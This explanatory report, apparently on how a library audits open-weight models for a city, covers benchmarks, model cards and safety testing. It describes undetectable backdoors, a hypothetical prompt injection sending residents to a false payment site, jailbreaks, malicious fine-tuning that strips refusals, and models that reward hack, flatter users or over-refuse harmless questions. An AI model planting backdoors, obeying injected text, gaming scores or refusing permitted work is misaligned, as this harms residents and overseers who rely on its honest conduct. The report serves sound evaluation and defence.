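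Whether a better tool could always find a backdoor is partly a mathematical question. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or refuses applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on sample applications. But a dishonest firm could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

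In their definition, *h* is an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1. The firm instead delivers *h′* and keeps a key *k*. For any input *x*, the firm can use *k* to find a nearby input *x′* for which *h′*(*x′*) = −*h′*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell *h′* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, so the definition excludes searches that would take longer than the age of the universe.

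Suppose first that the bank has only black-box access: it can submit applications and see the answers but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can then put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Computer security already relies on this assumption, including when the library checks the signature on a model file. More testing wouldn't help the bank, because even someone who could query both the clean and the backdoored versions couldn't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Even if the bank saw examples of applications altered to trigger the backdoor, it couldn't use them to make new ones.

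With white-box access, the bank has the weights, the architecture and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues still prove undetectability, but only for two much narrower classes of model: random Fourier features and a simple network with one hidden layer. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers the method needs. Detecting the cheating would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the simple network, it is related to finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph.

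Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor, but their 2022 proofs don't fully support this for open-weight language models. Their result for all classifiers applies only to testers who can't look inside the model, but an auditor of an open-weight model can. Their results for testers with full access apply only to models far simpler than a language model with dozens of layers. The proofs therefore leave open whether an auditor with the weights of a large language model could find every backdoor in it, though they do show that full access isn't enough for some simpler models.

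They also weaken two obvious remedies. The bank might train the classifier a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this. The bank might also add random noise to each application before classifying it. This can work if the bank knows roughly how large the firm's alterations are, but a firm that expects the noise can plan for it, and enough noise to defeat a large alteration may ruin the classifier for honest applicants.

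Practical detectors do better against backdoors that researchers have planted in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples. It then looks for signs that a candidate trigger is changing the model's outputs and internal activity. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same response, so a backdoor that makes code slightly less secure, in a different way each time, is harder to detect. Results on backdoors planted by researchers are also likely to overstate how well a scanner would do against a real attacker, who can study a published scanner before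 choosing what to plant.

### What is a clean scan worth?

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and a backdoor scanner catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true share of compromised models. Scanning 100,000 models would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
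| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, are compromised. Clean models are so much more common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the compromised ones. A library that treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse about 55 developers for every compromised model it caught. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 are compromised, or about 1 in 9,500. The risk was 1 in 1,000 before the scan, so a pass cuts it by a factor of more than nine.

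For a library that considers 200 models a year, this means about ten false alarms a year and, on average, one compromised model every five years. The staff would need a way to investigate flags, or they would soon start ignoring them. A different kind of test could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 81 of the 90 compromised models but only about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. About a quarter of the models flagged twice would be compromised. Running the same scanner again would probably repeat its mistakes.

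The calculation gives another reason to establish provenance first. Suppose 1 in 50 copies uploaded by strangers is compromised. With the same scanner, about 27% of the flagged copies would be compromised, as would about 1 in 470 of those that passed. A stranger's copy that passed would still be riskier than an unscanned model from the original group. The library may reduce the risk more by accepting only files it can trace to a known developer than by any scan.

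The result depends even more on the 90% catch rate. If an attacker used an undetectable backdoor, the scanner would flag 5% of compromised models, the same rate as for clean ones. It would pass 95 of the 100 compromised models and 94,905 of the clean ones, so 1 in 1,000 of the models that passed would be compromised, the same proportion as before the scan. A library that reports "no backdoor found" should therefore name the scanner and the kinds of backdoor for which it has a measured catch rate.

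### What model cards contain

After checking the files, the library reviews the model card. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched for safety-related keywords, using categories from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

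Of the 500 models, 498 had a card of some kind. Safety-specific fields appeared for 376 models (75.2%). An explicit licence accompanied 425 (85%), but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. The most common safety topic was information security, with keywords in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

The 75.2% comes from a keyword search, which can show that a model's documentation mentions safety but not that its developers tested for it. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consist of general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures observed or the conditions in which the safeguards stop working. Such a warning would be of little use to the city, which would want to know which questions the model got wrong and whether anyone had asked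 them in the languages its residents speak.

Among the 500 models, the more popular ones were no better documented than the rest. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered more: Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety terms, and Qwen's fewer. So the library can't use popularity to judge documentation. Users also don't seem to put much pressure on developers to write better cards, although a keyword count wouldn't capture an improvement made by replacing ten vague sentences with one precise one.

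Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, studied a larger and more varied group of 7,903 Hugging Face projects. Using statistical controls, they found a strong association between reporting performance evaluations and documenting risks. But among 789 entries to the site's most popular leaderboard, the high performers disclosed less about risks. One plausible explanation is that careful teams tend to report both, while teams competing for a rank concentrate on what improves it. The study is observational, so it can't establish whether this is the cause. Either way, a high rank doesn't justify a less careful review by the library of a model's risk section.

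Chae and colleagues also found conflicts in licensing, which looks like the most straightforward part of the documentation. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute. Alibaba applies these licences to Qwen models and also publishes a usage policy with restrictions, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the policy. They add that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and had no real notice of. These licences rest on copyright, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

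The library can describe such questions accurately, but it can't resolve them. An entry such as "Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy that the licence does not mention" would be more useful to the city's lawyers than "open source". For the 75 models with no explicit licence, the safest entry is that the developer has not clearly given permission.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open repositories. Developers would have to name the upstream models that influenced their model, including through synthetic data, explain where its safety training came from, and report how it behaved in safety tests. The card would make omissions much easier to see, but a developer could still fill in every field untruthfully.

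### Scoring openness

Specialists disagree about what makes a model open, so researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, who run the European Open Source AI Index, assess 14 features of openness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The features cover what a developer has released (such as training data, weights and code), documentation (including the model card, a data sheet and scientific papers), and the terms and means of access (such as the licence). The researchers judge each feature open, partly open or closed, and link to the evidence.

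Apertus, the Swiss model, comes close to the ideal on such a scale. Its developers published the weights, the training code, saved versions from different stages of training, and the means to rebuild the training data. A resident who suspected the model had learned from a particular website could search the data instead of asking the developers. A researcher who found an odd behaviour could check the saved versions to see when it first appeared.

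SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is also a public project, led by the national programme AI Singapore. But its developers built it on weights from commercial companies, including Google's Gemma 3. AI Singapore can document the training it added, but not the data Google used to train Gemma, which Google hasn't published. The index has separate entries for the base model's data and the finished model's data. A single entry for "training data" would either understate what AI Singapore can disclose or hide the larger gap in what is known about the base model.

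Government sponsorship is a poor guide to what an auditor will be able to inspect in a model such as SEA-LION. Being less open doesn't make SEA-LION a worse model, though. Starting from Gemma saved a great deal of computing, and a resident who writes in Thai or Tamil may well get better answers from SEA-LION than from a more open model.

Adding the features into one score loses information that the library needs. A model with excellent papers and closed training data could get the same total as one with open data and hardly any papers. An auditor looking for copied test questions in the training data could work only with the second model, while a newcomer trying to understand the design might prefer the first. The library should therefore publish a separate judgement for each feature. It should also avoid presenting openness as safety, since a well-documented model can still be dangerous.

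### Which disclosures can an outsider check?

The index, like the keyword study, mostly records whether a developer has disclosed something. An outsider's chance of finding out whether a disclosure is true depends on its type.

| Disclosure | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Yes, from the files. |
| Base model | Often, with a lineage test, if the base model's weights are public. Influence through distillation is much harder to confirm. |
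| Licence | The text, yes. Whether the developer had the right to grant it may depend on upstream licences and undisclosed data. |
| Intended use | Only for consistency with the licence and the use policy, because it is a statement of purpose. |
| Evaluation scores | Yes, by repeating the test, if the developer published the questions, settings and scoring method. |
| Training data, if published | Partly. Anyone can inspect the data, but proving that the developer used all of it and nothing else is difficult. |
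| Training data, if only described | Hardly at all. A model that recites a text has probably seen it, but one that doesn't recite it may have seen it too. |
| Safety training | Its effects, partly. The method and the data usually can't be confirmed from the weights. |

Evaluation scores deserve priority because an outsider can often check them with little effort. If a developer reports 84% on a public test and the library gets 83% with the same settings, the difference may be due to chance. If the library gets 61%, it should ask the developer for an explanation before accusing anyone, because a wrong prompt format can easily lower a score. Even if the scores match, the model may have seen the questions during training.

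False statements about training data are the hardest to expose. When a developer describes the data without releasing it, an auditor can look for contradictions between the description and the model's behavior. For example, if a developer claims to have used no text from after 2024 and the model reliably describes events of 2025, the model card is wrong. But most omissions produce no such contradiction, so a developer can leave out an embarrassing source with little risk of discovery.

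Publishing the training data and code, as the Apertus developers did, lets outsiders verify how a model was made. An outsider could in principle repeat the whole training run, but for a large model this takes a supercomputer, and small differences in hardware can lead to slightly different weights. Checking versions of the model saved during training takes less computing power. The auditor takes one, continues training it for a short stretch with the published data, and sees whether the result is close to the next saved version. Falsifying any stretch is risky for a developer who doesn't know which one the auditor will pick.

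Even a successful repetition of the training could miss a backdoor. In the white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest developer uses the stated data and method but manipulates the random numbers, so an auditor who repeats the training with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, that the developer could prove it had drawn them fairly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. All three options require an agreement before training begins. A library that receives a finished model eight months after its release is too late to ask for one, but a government paying for a new public model could write it into the contract.

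## What does a performance audit measure?

A performance audit measures how well a model does its job. The library can run one after checking the model's file and documentation. The auditors give the model a set of tasks, score its output, and compare the score with a pass mark or an alternative's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks used to test many models.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes Germany's passports. They had seen public bodies choose models because of press coverage, or because they assumed a German company's model would handle German better. MÖVE gives these buyers test results to compare, and its designers also tested how reliable its rankings are.

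### Choosing the task and the questions

A model that "answers residents' questions" might answer from memory, from a page it is given, or from pages it must first find. MÖVE supplies the text along with the question, because office staff usually work from a particular document. Its other two performance tasks are summarising documents and listing their main topics as keywords.

The questions come from three sources:

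| Dataset | Questions | Average length of supplied text | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-QuAD | 4,710 | 214 words | An existing research dataset built on Wikipedia |
| KIKC QA | 72 | 394 words | Written for MÖVE from nine public-administration documents |
| FAQ-LAW | 129 | 5,573 words | Ministries' own question-and-answer pages about three laws |

The FAQ-LAW dataset most closely resembles the work of the city's help desk. The model receives a citizen's question and the full text of a law, and must reply in at most five sentences that an ordinary reader can follow. Models did worst on this dataset, averaging 0.594 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.676 on KIKC QA. A small Qwen model ranked first of 39 on KIKC QA but twentieth on FAQ-LAW, where Dalerci and colleagues found systematic errors in its answers. A city that saw only the short-text result from KIKC QA could easily have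 picked this model.

The help desk has an advantage over most benchmark designers because it already has residents' real enquiries, which tend to be less tidy than questions that staff invent. The library's staff could draw 500 of these enquiries at random, remove the personal details, and have people who know the rules write the correct answers.

### Prompts, settings and marking

Dalerci and colleagues chose mostly open-weight models, which offices can run on their own machines. They included models that the federal government's IT provider already offered its staff, small models that fit on a good laptop, and models that other groups had fine-tuned for German. The newest of the 39 models dates from December 2025, so the published ranking omits many models that a buyer would now consider.

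For each dataset, every model got the same German prompt and used its developer's default settings for randomness. If a document was too long for a model, the testers cut off the end. To test the effect of prompt wording, they also ran 15 models on 850 summaries of EU laws with three different prompts. Some models moved as many as seven places in the overall ranking, but the changes were in the middle and did not turn weak models into strong ones. The typical model's score varied by only 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart.

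Marking is harder than it sounds when answers are free text. MÖVE's question-answering score is the average of four measures:

- how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer;
- how well its factual claims match those in the reference;
- what share of its claims the supplied text supports (faithfulness);
- how often irrelevant material in the text led it into a wrong claim, with fewer such errors scoring higher.

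Another language model, GPT-4o Mini, scores the last three. If an answer makes five claims and the text supports four, its faithfulness is 0.8. Because of this averaging, a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and a city can't tell from the table how many residents would get a wrong answer.

No model scored highest on every task. Mistral Large 2.1 led on questions with 0.704, Mistral Large 3 on summaries with 0.780, and Google's much smaller Gemma2 9B on topics with 0.671. Large models were consistently good, while small ones ranged from excellent to useless, so testing is most useful to a buyer whose server can run only small models.

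### How much of a score is luck?

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 500 questions from the same source would probably give a slightly different score. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

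Scores on part of a test are much less certain than the overall score. If only 25 of the 500 questions concern housing benefit, a score of 80% on those has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A city that worries most about benefits should make these questions a larger share of the test than they are of enquiries, then reduce their weight in the overall score to match.

Questions are often not independent, either. Say the staff write ten questions about each of 50 web pages. A model that misreads one page may get most of its ten wrong. If the correlation between questions on the same page is 0.2, the 500 questions give about as much information as 179 independent ones (500 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2), and the interval widens to nearly 6 points. MÖVE's 129 legal questions cover just three laws. Dalerci and colleagues calculate their intervals by repeatedly redrawing items from within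 each dataset, which gives a fair idea of how scores would change with similar questions about those laws, but questions about a fourth law could change them more.

### Comparing the model with an alternative

Now a second model scores 83%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the 3-point gap is 1.2 standard errors, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. On this evidence, the two models could be equally good.

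That calculation treats the models as if each had answered a different 500 questions. If they answered the same ones, the auditors can compare them question by question and concentrate on those where only one model was right. Both columns below are consistent with scores of 80% and 83%:

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 350 |
| Only the 80% model right | 10 | 50 |
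| Only the 83% model right | 25 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 35 |

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then occur about 1.7% of the time, so in the left column the 83% model is probably better. A split at least as uneven as 65 to 50 would occur nearly one time in five, so it doesn't show which model is better. Pairing requires no extra testing, because the auditors only have to keep the result for each question instead of just the total.

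Dalerci and colleagues use a blunter rule and call two models indistinguishable if their intervals overlap. On question answering, this leaves the leader tied with 15 others. The rule is stricter than the usual test, because the intervals of two equally precise scores stop overlapping only when *z* reaches about 2.8. All 39 models were tested on the same items, so a paired analysis might well distinguish some of the 16 from each other. Until one is done, a city could reasonably choose among them on price.

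MÖVE's leading group also depends on how its designers combine the datasets. They give each dataset equal weight, so 72 office questions count as much as 4,710 about Wikipedia articles. When they tried weighting by number of questions, the group shrank from 16 models to 4. With that weighting, about 96% of the score would come from the Wikipedia questions, making the result more precise but less relevant to the city.

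If the library tests many candidates and lists the winner, luck will inflate the winner's score. Suppose 20 models would each get 80% in the long run and their errors are unrelated. The top score will be about 83% on average. Retesting the winner on fresh questions and publishing the new score removes this bias.

The most useful alternative to compare a model with may be the existing service rather than another model. A help desk model that answers 92% of questions correctly is a poor replacement for staff who answer 97% correctly, but it may be a good one if residents currently wait four days for a reply.

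### Can the city afford to run it?

Open weights are of little use without the hardware and staff to run them, as Tan and colleagues argue, so a public body may have to rule out the best model in the table because it cannot run it.

Memory is the first obstacle, because the server needs working memory for each conversation on top of the 35 gigabytes for the city's 4-bit copy. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the common 70-billion-weight design used by Llama 3.3, each token takes up about a third of a megabyte, so a 6,000-token conversation, such as a question with a long web page attached, takes about 2 gigabytes. A 48-gigabyte card has room for the model and at most six such conversations at once.

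Speed depends largely on how fast the card can read the weights, since it must read all 35 gigabytes to generate each token of a single reply. At 900 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most about 26 tokens a second, so a 200-token answer takes at least about 8 seconds. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion per token, so it needs more memory than the 70-billion model but can generate text much faster. The auditors should measure waiting times with as many simultaneous users as the city expects at its busiest hour, and report the slowest replies as well as the average.

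The cost of each answer depends on demand. If a server costs €1,500 a month, each answer costs 30 cents at 5,000 questions a month and 3 cents at 50,000.

MÖVE reports energy use rather than speed or money, and energy use varies far more between models than quality does. The 39 models used between 0.647 and 40.6 watt-hours per query. On question answering, Gemma2 9B scored 0.693 with 0.235 watt-hours, while the top-scoring model scored 0.704 with almost eight times as much. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, used more energy than others of similar size. On average, these steps made up about half of their output.

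The energy figures are estimates based on each model's size and the length of its output. When Dalerci and colleagues compared 31 runs with hardware readings, the typical estimate was close, but the worst was too low by a factor of nine. The method ignores the energy a model uses to read its input, so it is least accurate for long documents and short answers, such as when a help desk's model reads a whole law to write five sentences.

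### What an English-only test misses

A model's high score in English is weak evidence of how well it will serve a resident who writes in Tamil. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with native speakers involved at every stage. Machine-translating an English test would have been cheaper, but it introduces errors and loses cultural detail. Some English items also make no sense in other languages. The team dropped instructions about capital letters, for example, because several of the region's scripts have none.

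Susanto and colleagues write their prompts in the language they are testing, and they lower a model's instruction-following score if it replies in a different language. In MÖVE, a small EuroLLM model designed for European languages wrote fewer than half of its summaries in German, even though the prompts and documents were in German.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report from AI Singapore, gives results from an updated version of the SEA-HELM benchmark that adds Malay and Burmese. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 70.78 in Indonesian, 21.83 in Tamil and 4.98 in Burmese, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. The model is good for some residents and almost useless for others, which its mediocre average of 49.30 does not show. AI Singapore's further training raised the Tamil score to 56.35 and the Burmese score to 31.35. AI Singapore maintains the benchmark and built the improved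 model, so an outside replication would be welcome, but the gap between languages in the original model's scores is too large to dismiss.

Waiting time also depends on the language. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, a smaller Nemotron model splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION model. At the same number of tokens per second, a reply in Tamil would take about five times as long to appear, and a long web page might no longer fit in the context window. The library should publish a score and a waiting time for each language the city serves.

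### Leaked questions, faulty marking and the wrong ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs tests to check whether it works. Developers had competed on this benchmark for about a year and a half when OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026 and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

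One reason was contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Even a little contamination can matter when models' scores are close. If a model that would normally get 75% has memorised the answers to 60 of 500 questions, it gets those 60 right plus 330 of the other 440, for a score of 78%. Auditors can search a fully open model's training data for the questions. With other models, they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops.

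The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct repairs. Such faults are probably rarer among the remaining problems, since OpenAI chose the ones that models failed most often. A model can lose points for a correct repair, and a model that has memorised the original repair may pass a faulty test that a more capable one fails. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the set "Flawed" in September.

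The library could have two experts answer each question separately before any model is tested on it, and discard any they can't agree on. It should also check a sample of the answers marked correct, because if the staff review only the failures, every correction will raise the score.

An AI judge can also be wrong. Dalerci and colleagues had three models mark the same 200 answers for each measure. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.67 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. Only factual correctness on questions reached that minimum, at 0.68. Faithfulness scored 0.51, and GPT-4o Mini was the harshest judge on 90% of the samples. It sometimes marked an answer as unfaithful when the answer matched the reference exactly. Human markers often agree no better on such judgements, but a city should still have people mark a few hundred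 answers before it relies on the software.

A test with clean questions and careful marking can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. MÖVE's topic task is supposed to show whether a model can identify what a document is about. But scores fell steeply as output got longer, and Dalerci and colleagues say they can't tell whether the long-winded models misunderstood the documents or just ignored the instruction to be brief. Both failures matter when a program files documents automatically, but the second may be only a mild annoyance to a human reader.

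MÖVE's test of German constitutional values has a more serious problem. Models wrote about values such as freedom and equality, and two automatic markers rated each text as for, neutral or against. DeepSeek R1 was among the ten highest-scoring models according to one marker and second from bottom according to the other, so the markers can't both be measuring the same quality well. Balanced arguments also tend to count as neutral, so a thoughtful essay on the limits of freedom would score below simple praise. The designers warn that the scores are not a performance ranking.

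### Private test sets

Developers can't train on questions that nobody outside the library has seen, which is partly why MÖVE combines public datasets with its own. Adding the private questions changed four of the top ten places in question answering and moved 16 of the 39 models by at least five places. Dalerci and colleagues did not test for contamination, and these changes don't prove it, since the private questions are also few and cover different subjects.

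Test material is hard to keep secret. MÖVE's designers don't name the ministry whose publications they used, but those documents and their summaries were already on a public website, where a developer could have collected them. The team also ran the largest models through commercial services and used OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini as the judge, so outside companies received private material and the team must rely on them not to train on it. With open-weight models, the library can avoid this by running both the tested model and the judge on its own machines.

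Keeping questions private doesn't fix faulty ones or poor construct validity, and may make both problems worse, because outsiders can't find the mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were open to inspection. With a private set, a developer who gets a bad score has to trust that the questions were fair, the marking was right, and no competitor saw the questions beforehand.

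The library can reduce how much people have to trust it. It could publish 50 sample questions, let an independent reviewer read the rest, and release the whole set when it switches to a new one. It could also publish a hash of the question file before testing begins. When the questions come out a year later, anyone can confirm that the library didn't change them after seeing the results.

### What 460 out of 500 supports

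Interpreted most narrowly, the help-desk model's score means that in March, with this prompt and these settings, this file gave acceptable answers to 460 of the 500 questions, as judged by the library's markers. This interpretation requires no assumptions about other questions.

If the staff drew the 500 questions at random from last year's enquiries, they can also say that the model would probably have got between 90% and 94% of that year's enquiries right, by the same marking. If they made the questions up, the interval doesn't mean this, because there is no larger set of enquiries for it to describe. If they gave the model the correct web page each time, as MÖVE does, the 92% doesn't measure how well the city's search tool finds the page, which it will have to do before the model can answer.

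## What must a safety audit test when anyone can alter the model?

The library's 500 questions measure how useful the help-desk model is. Safety auditors want to know what harm it could do in three situations, each of which requires different tests.

The simplest case to test is ordinary use of the model as the developer published it. Suppose a resident writes that she has received an eviction notice and can't go on. The model might ignore the second half and reply only with a link to a housing form. It might also refuse a harmless question about throwing away old weedkiller because it mentions poison. Auditors can test for both failures by writing realistic conversations and having people read the replies.

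A hostile prompt is text written to make the unaltered model misbehave. A user may disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals (a jailbreak). A stranger may also hide instructions in an e-mail, a website or other material the model will read, which NIST calls agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. The help desk's model searches the city's web pages, so someone could post a comment under one of them instructing the model to send residents to a false payment site. Testers who search for such attacks are red-teaming the model.

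Finally, someone can download the weights and tamper with them. Auditors then need to know what a capable person could make the model do after removing its safeguards and perhaps training it further. This hardly affects the help desk, because the attacker alters a private copy, not the city's. But an altered copy that could help someone start an epidemic would endanger the city's residents along with everyone else.

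### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have often used it to estimate how much harm an open-weight release could do. The rate describes how the published weights respond to a particular set of prompts, so it is evidence about ordinary use and, if the prompts include jailbreaks, about hostile prompts. It provides very little evidence about tampering, because a model may refuse a question that it is able to answer.

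Even for hostile prompts, the result depends on how hard the testers try. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for terrorist misuse. It worded each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no purpose given, and as a question from a researcher. Comparing the replies can show whether claiming a profession is enough to change the answer. But the center tried each prompt only once and used no jailbreaks, so it treats every figure as a lower bound. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, it will usually refuse a single attempt, but someone who asks twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting an answer.

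SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and its ability on them was only a few months behind that of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

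SaferAI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability without removing any safeguards, but learned little about Opus 4.7's because that model refused so often. Refusals offer real protection in a closed model, since customers can't edit the weights. If an open-weight model refused as often, auditors would still have to test what it could do with the refusals removed.

GLM-5.2's tendency to comply with requests also has legitimate uses, as Hugging Face's staff found when they analysed the July 2026 attack. But someone with bad intentions gets the same help without knowing how to tamper with the model.

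### Independent tests of hostile prompts

Most published data on model safety comes from the models' developers. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds the evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those tested.

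For prompt injection, the tracker gives the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Weights | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's result would mean that about one attack in six works, and Argon's about one in 650. With a single attempt, Nemotron might have scored around 17% and looked much safer. Real attacks vary more than this, but the calculation shows why a tester must report how many attempts the attacker had.

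These figures matter a lot to the city because its help desk reads web pages all day. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection may not be due to open weights. The developers may have spent less on training the model to resist such attacks, and companies that serve closed models may also run filters that improve their results.

The difference between open and closed models is less clear on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's two best models in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did it in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. A library that assumed closed models behave well would be wrong about those two. The test had only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so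 Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times, but repeated runs don't widen the range of scenarios tested.

A testing team may also run out of ideas. Red-teaming competitions invite the public to invent new attacks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to analyse data from one large competition. A library could hardly run a competition for every model, but it could reuse the attacks that worked in earlier ones.

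### OpenAI attacks its own model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, which Casper and colleagues report was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI therefore delayed that release to find out first what an attacker could do with the weights.

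Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI call their method malicious fine-tuning. They acted as an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker can't build an equally good model from scratch but can do extensive further training on an existing one. The team used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

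The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while general ability stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and let it use a web browser or a computer terminal. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

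They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
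| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory instructions | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On Gryphon Free Response, the published model scored zero because it refused every question. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Auditors who tested only the published model would have recorded perfect behaviour, which was accurate for that version but not for the fine-tuned one.

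The altered model still had difficulty finding errors in laboratory instructions. On ProtocolQA, it scored below 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, even though the team had made extra training data for this skill. For TroubleshootingBench, people with doctorates in biology wrote up procedures they had used that nobody could find online, so the model could not have memorised them. It again scored below the experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped to run four more biology tests, in which the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

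In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures happened for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing tools, or giving up on promising ideas too soon.

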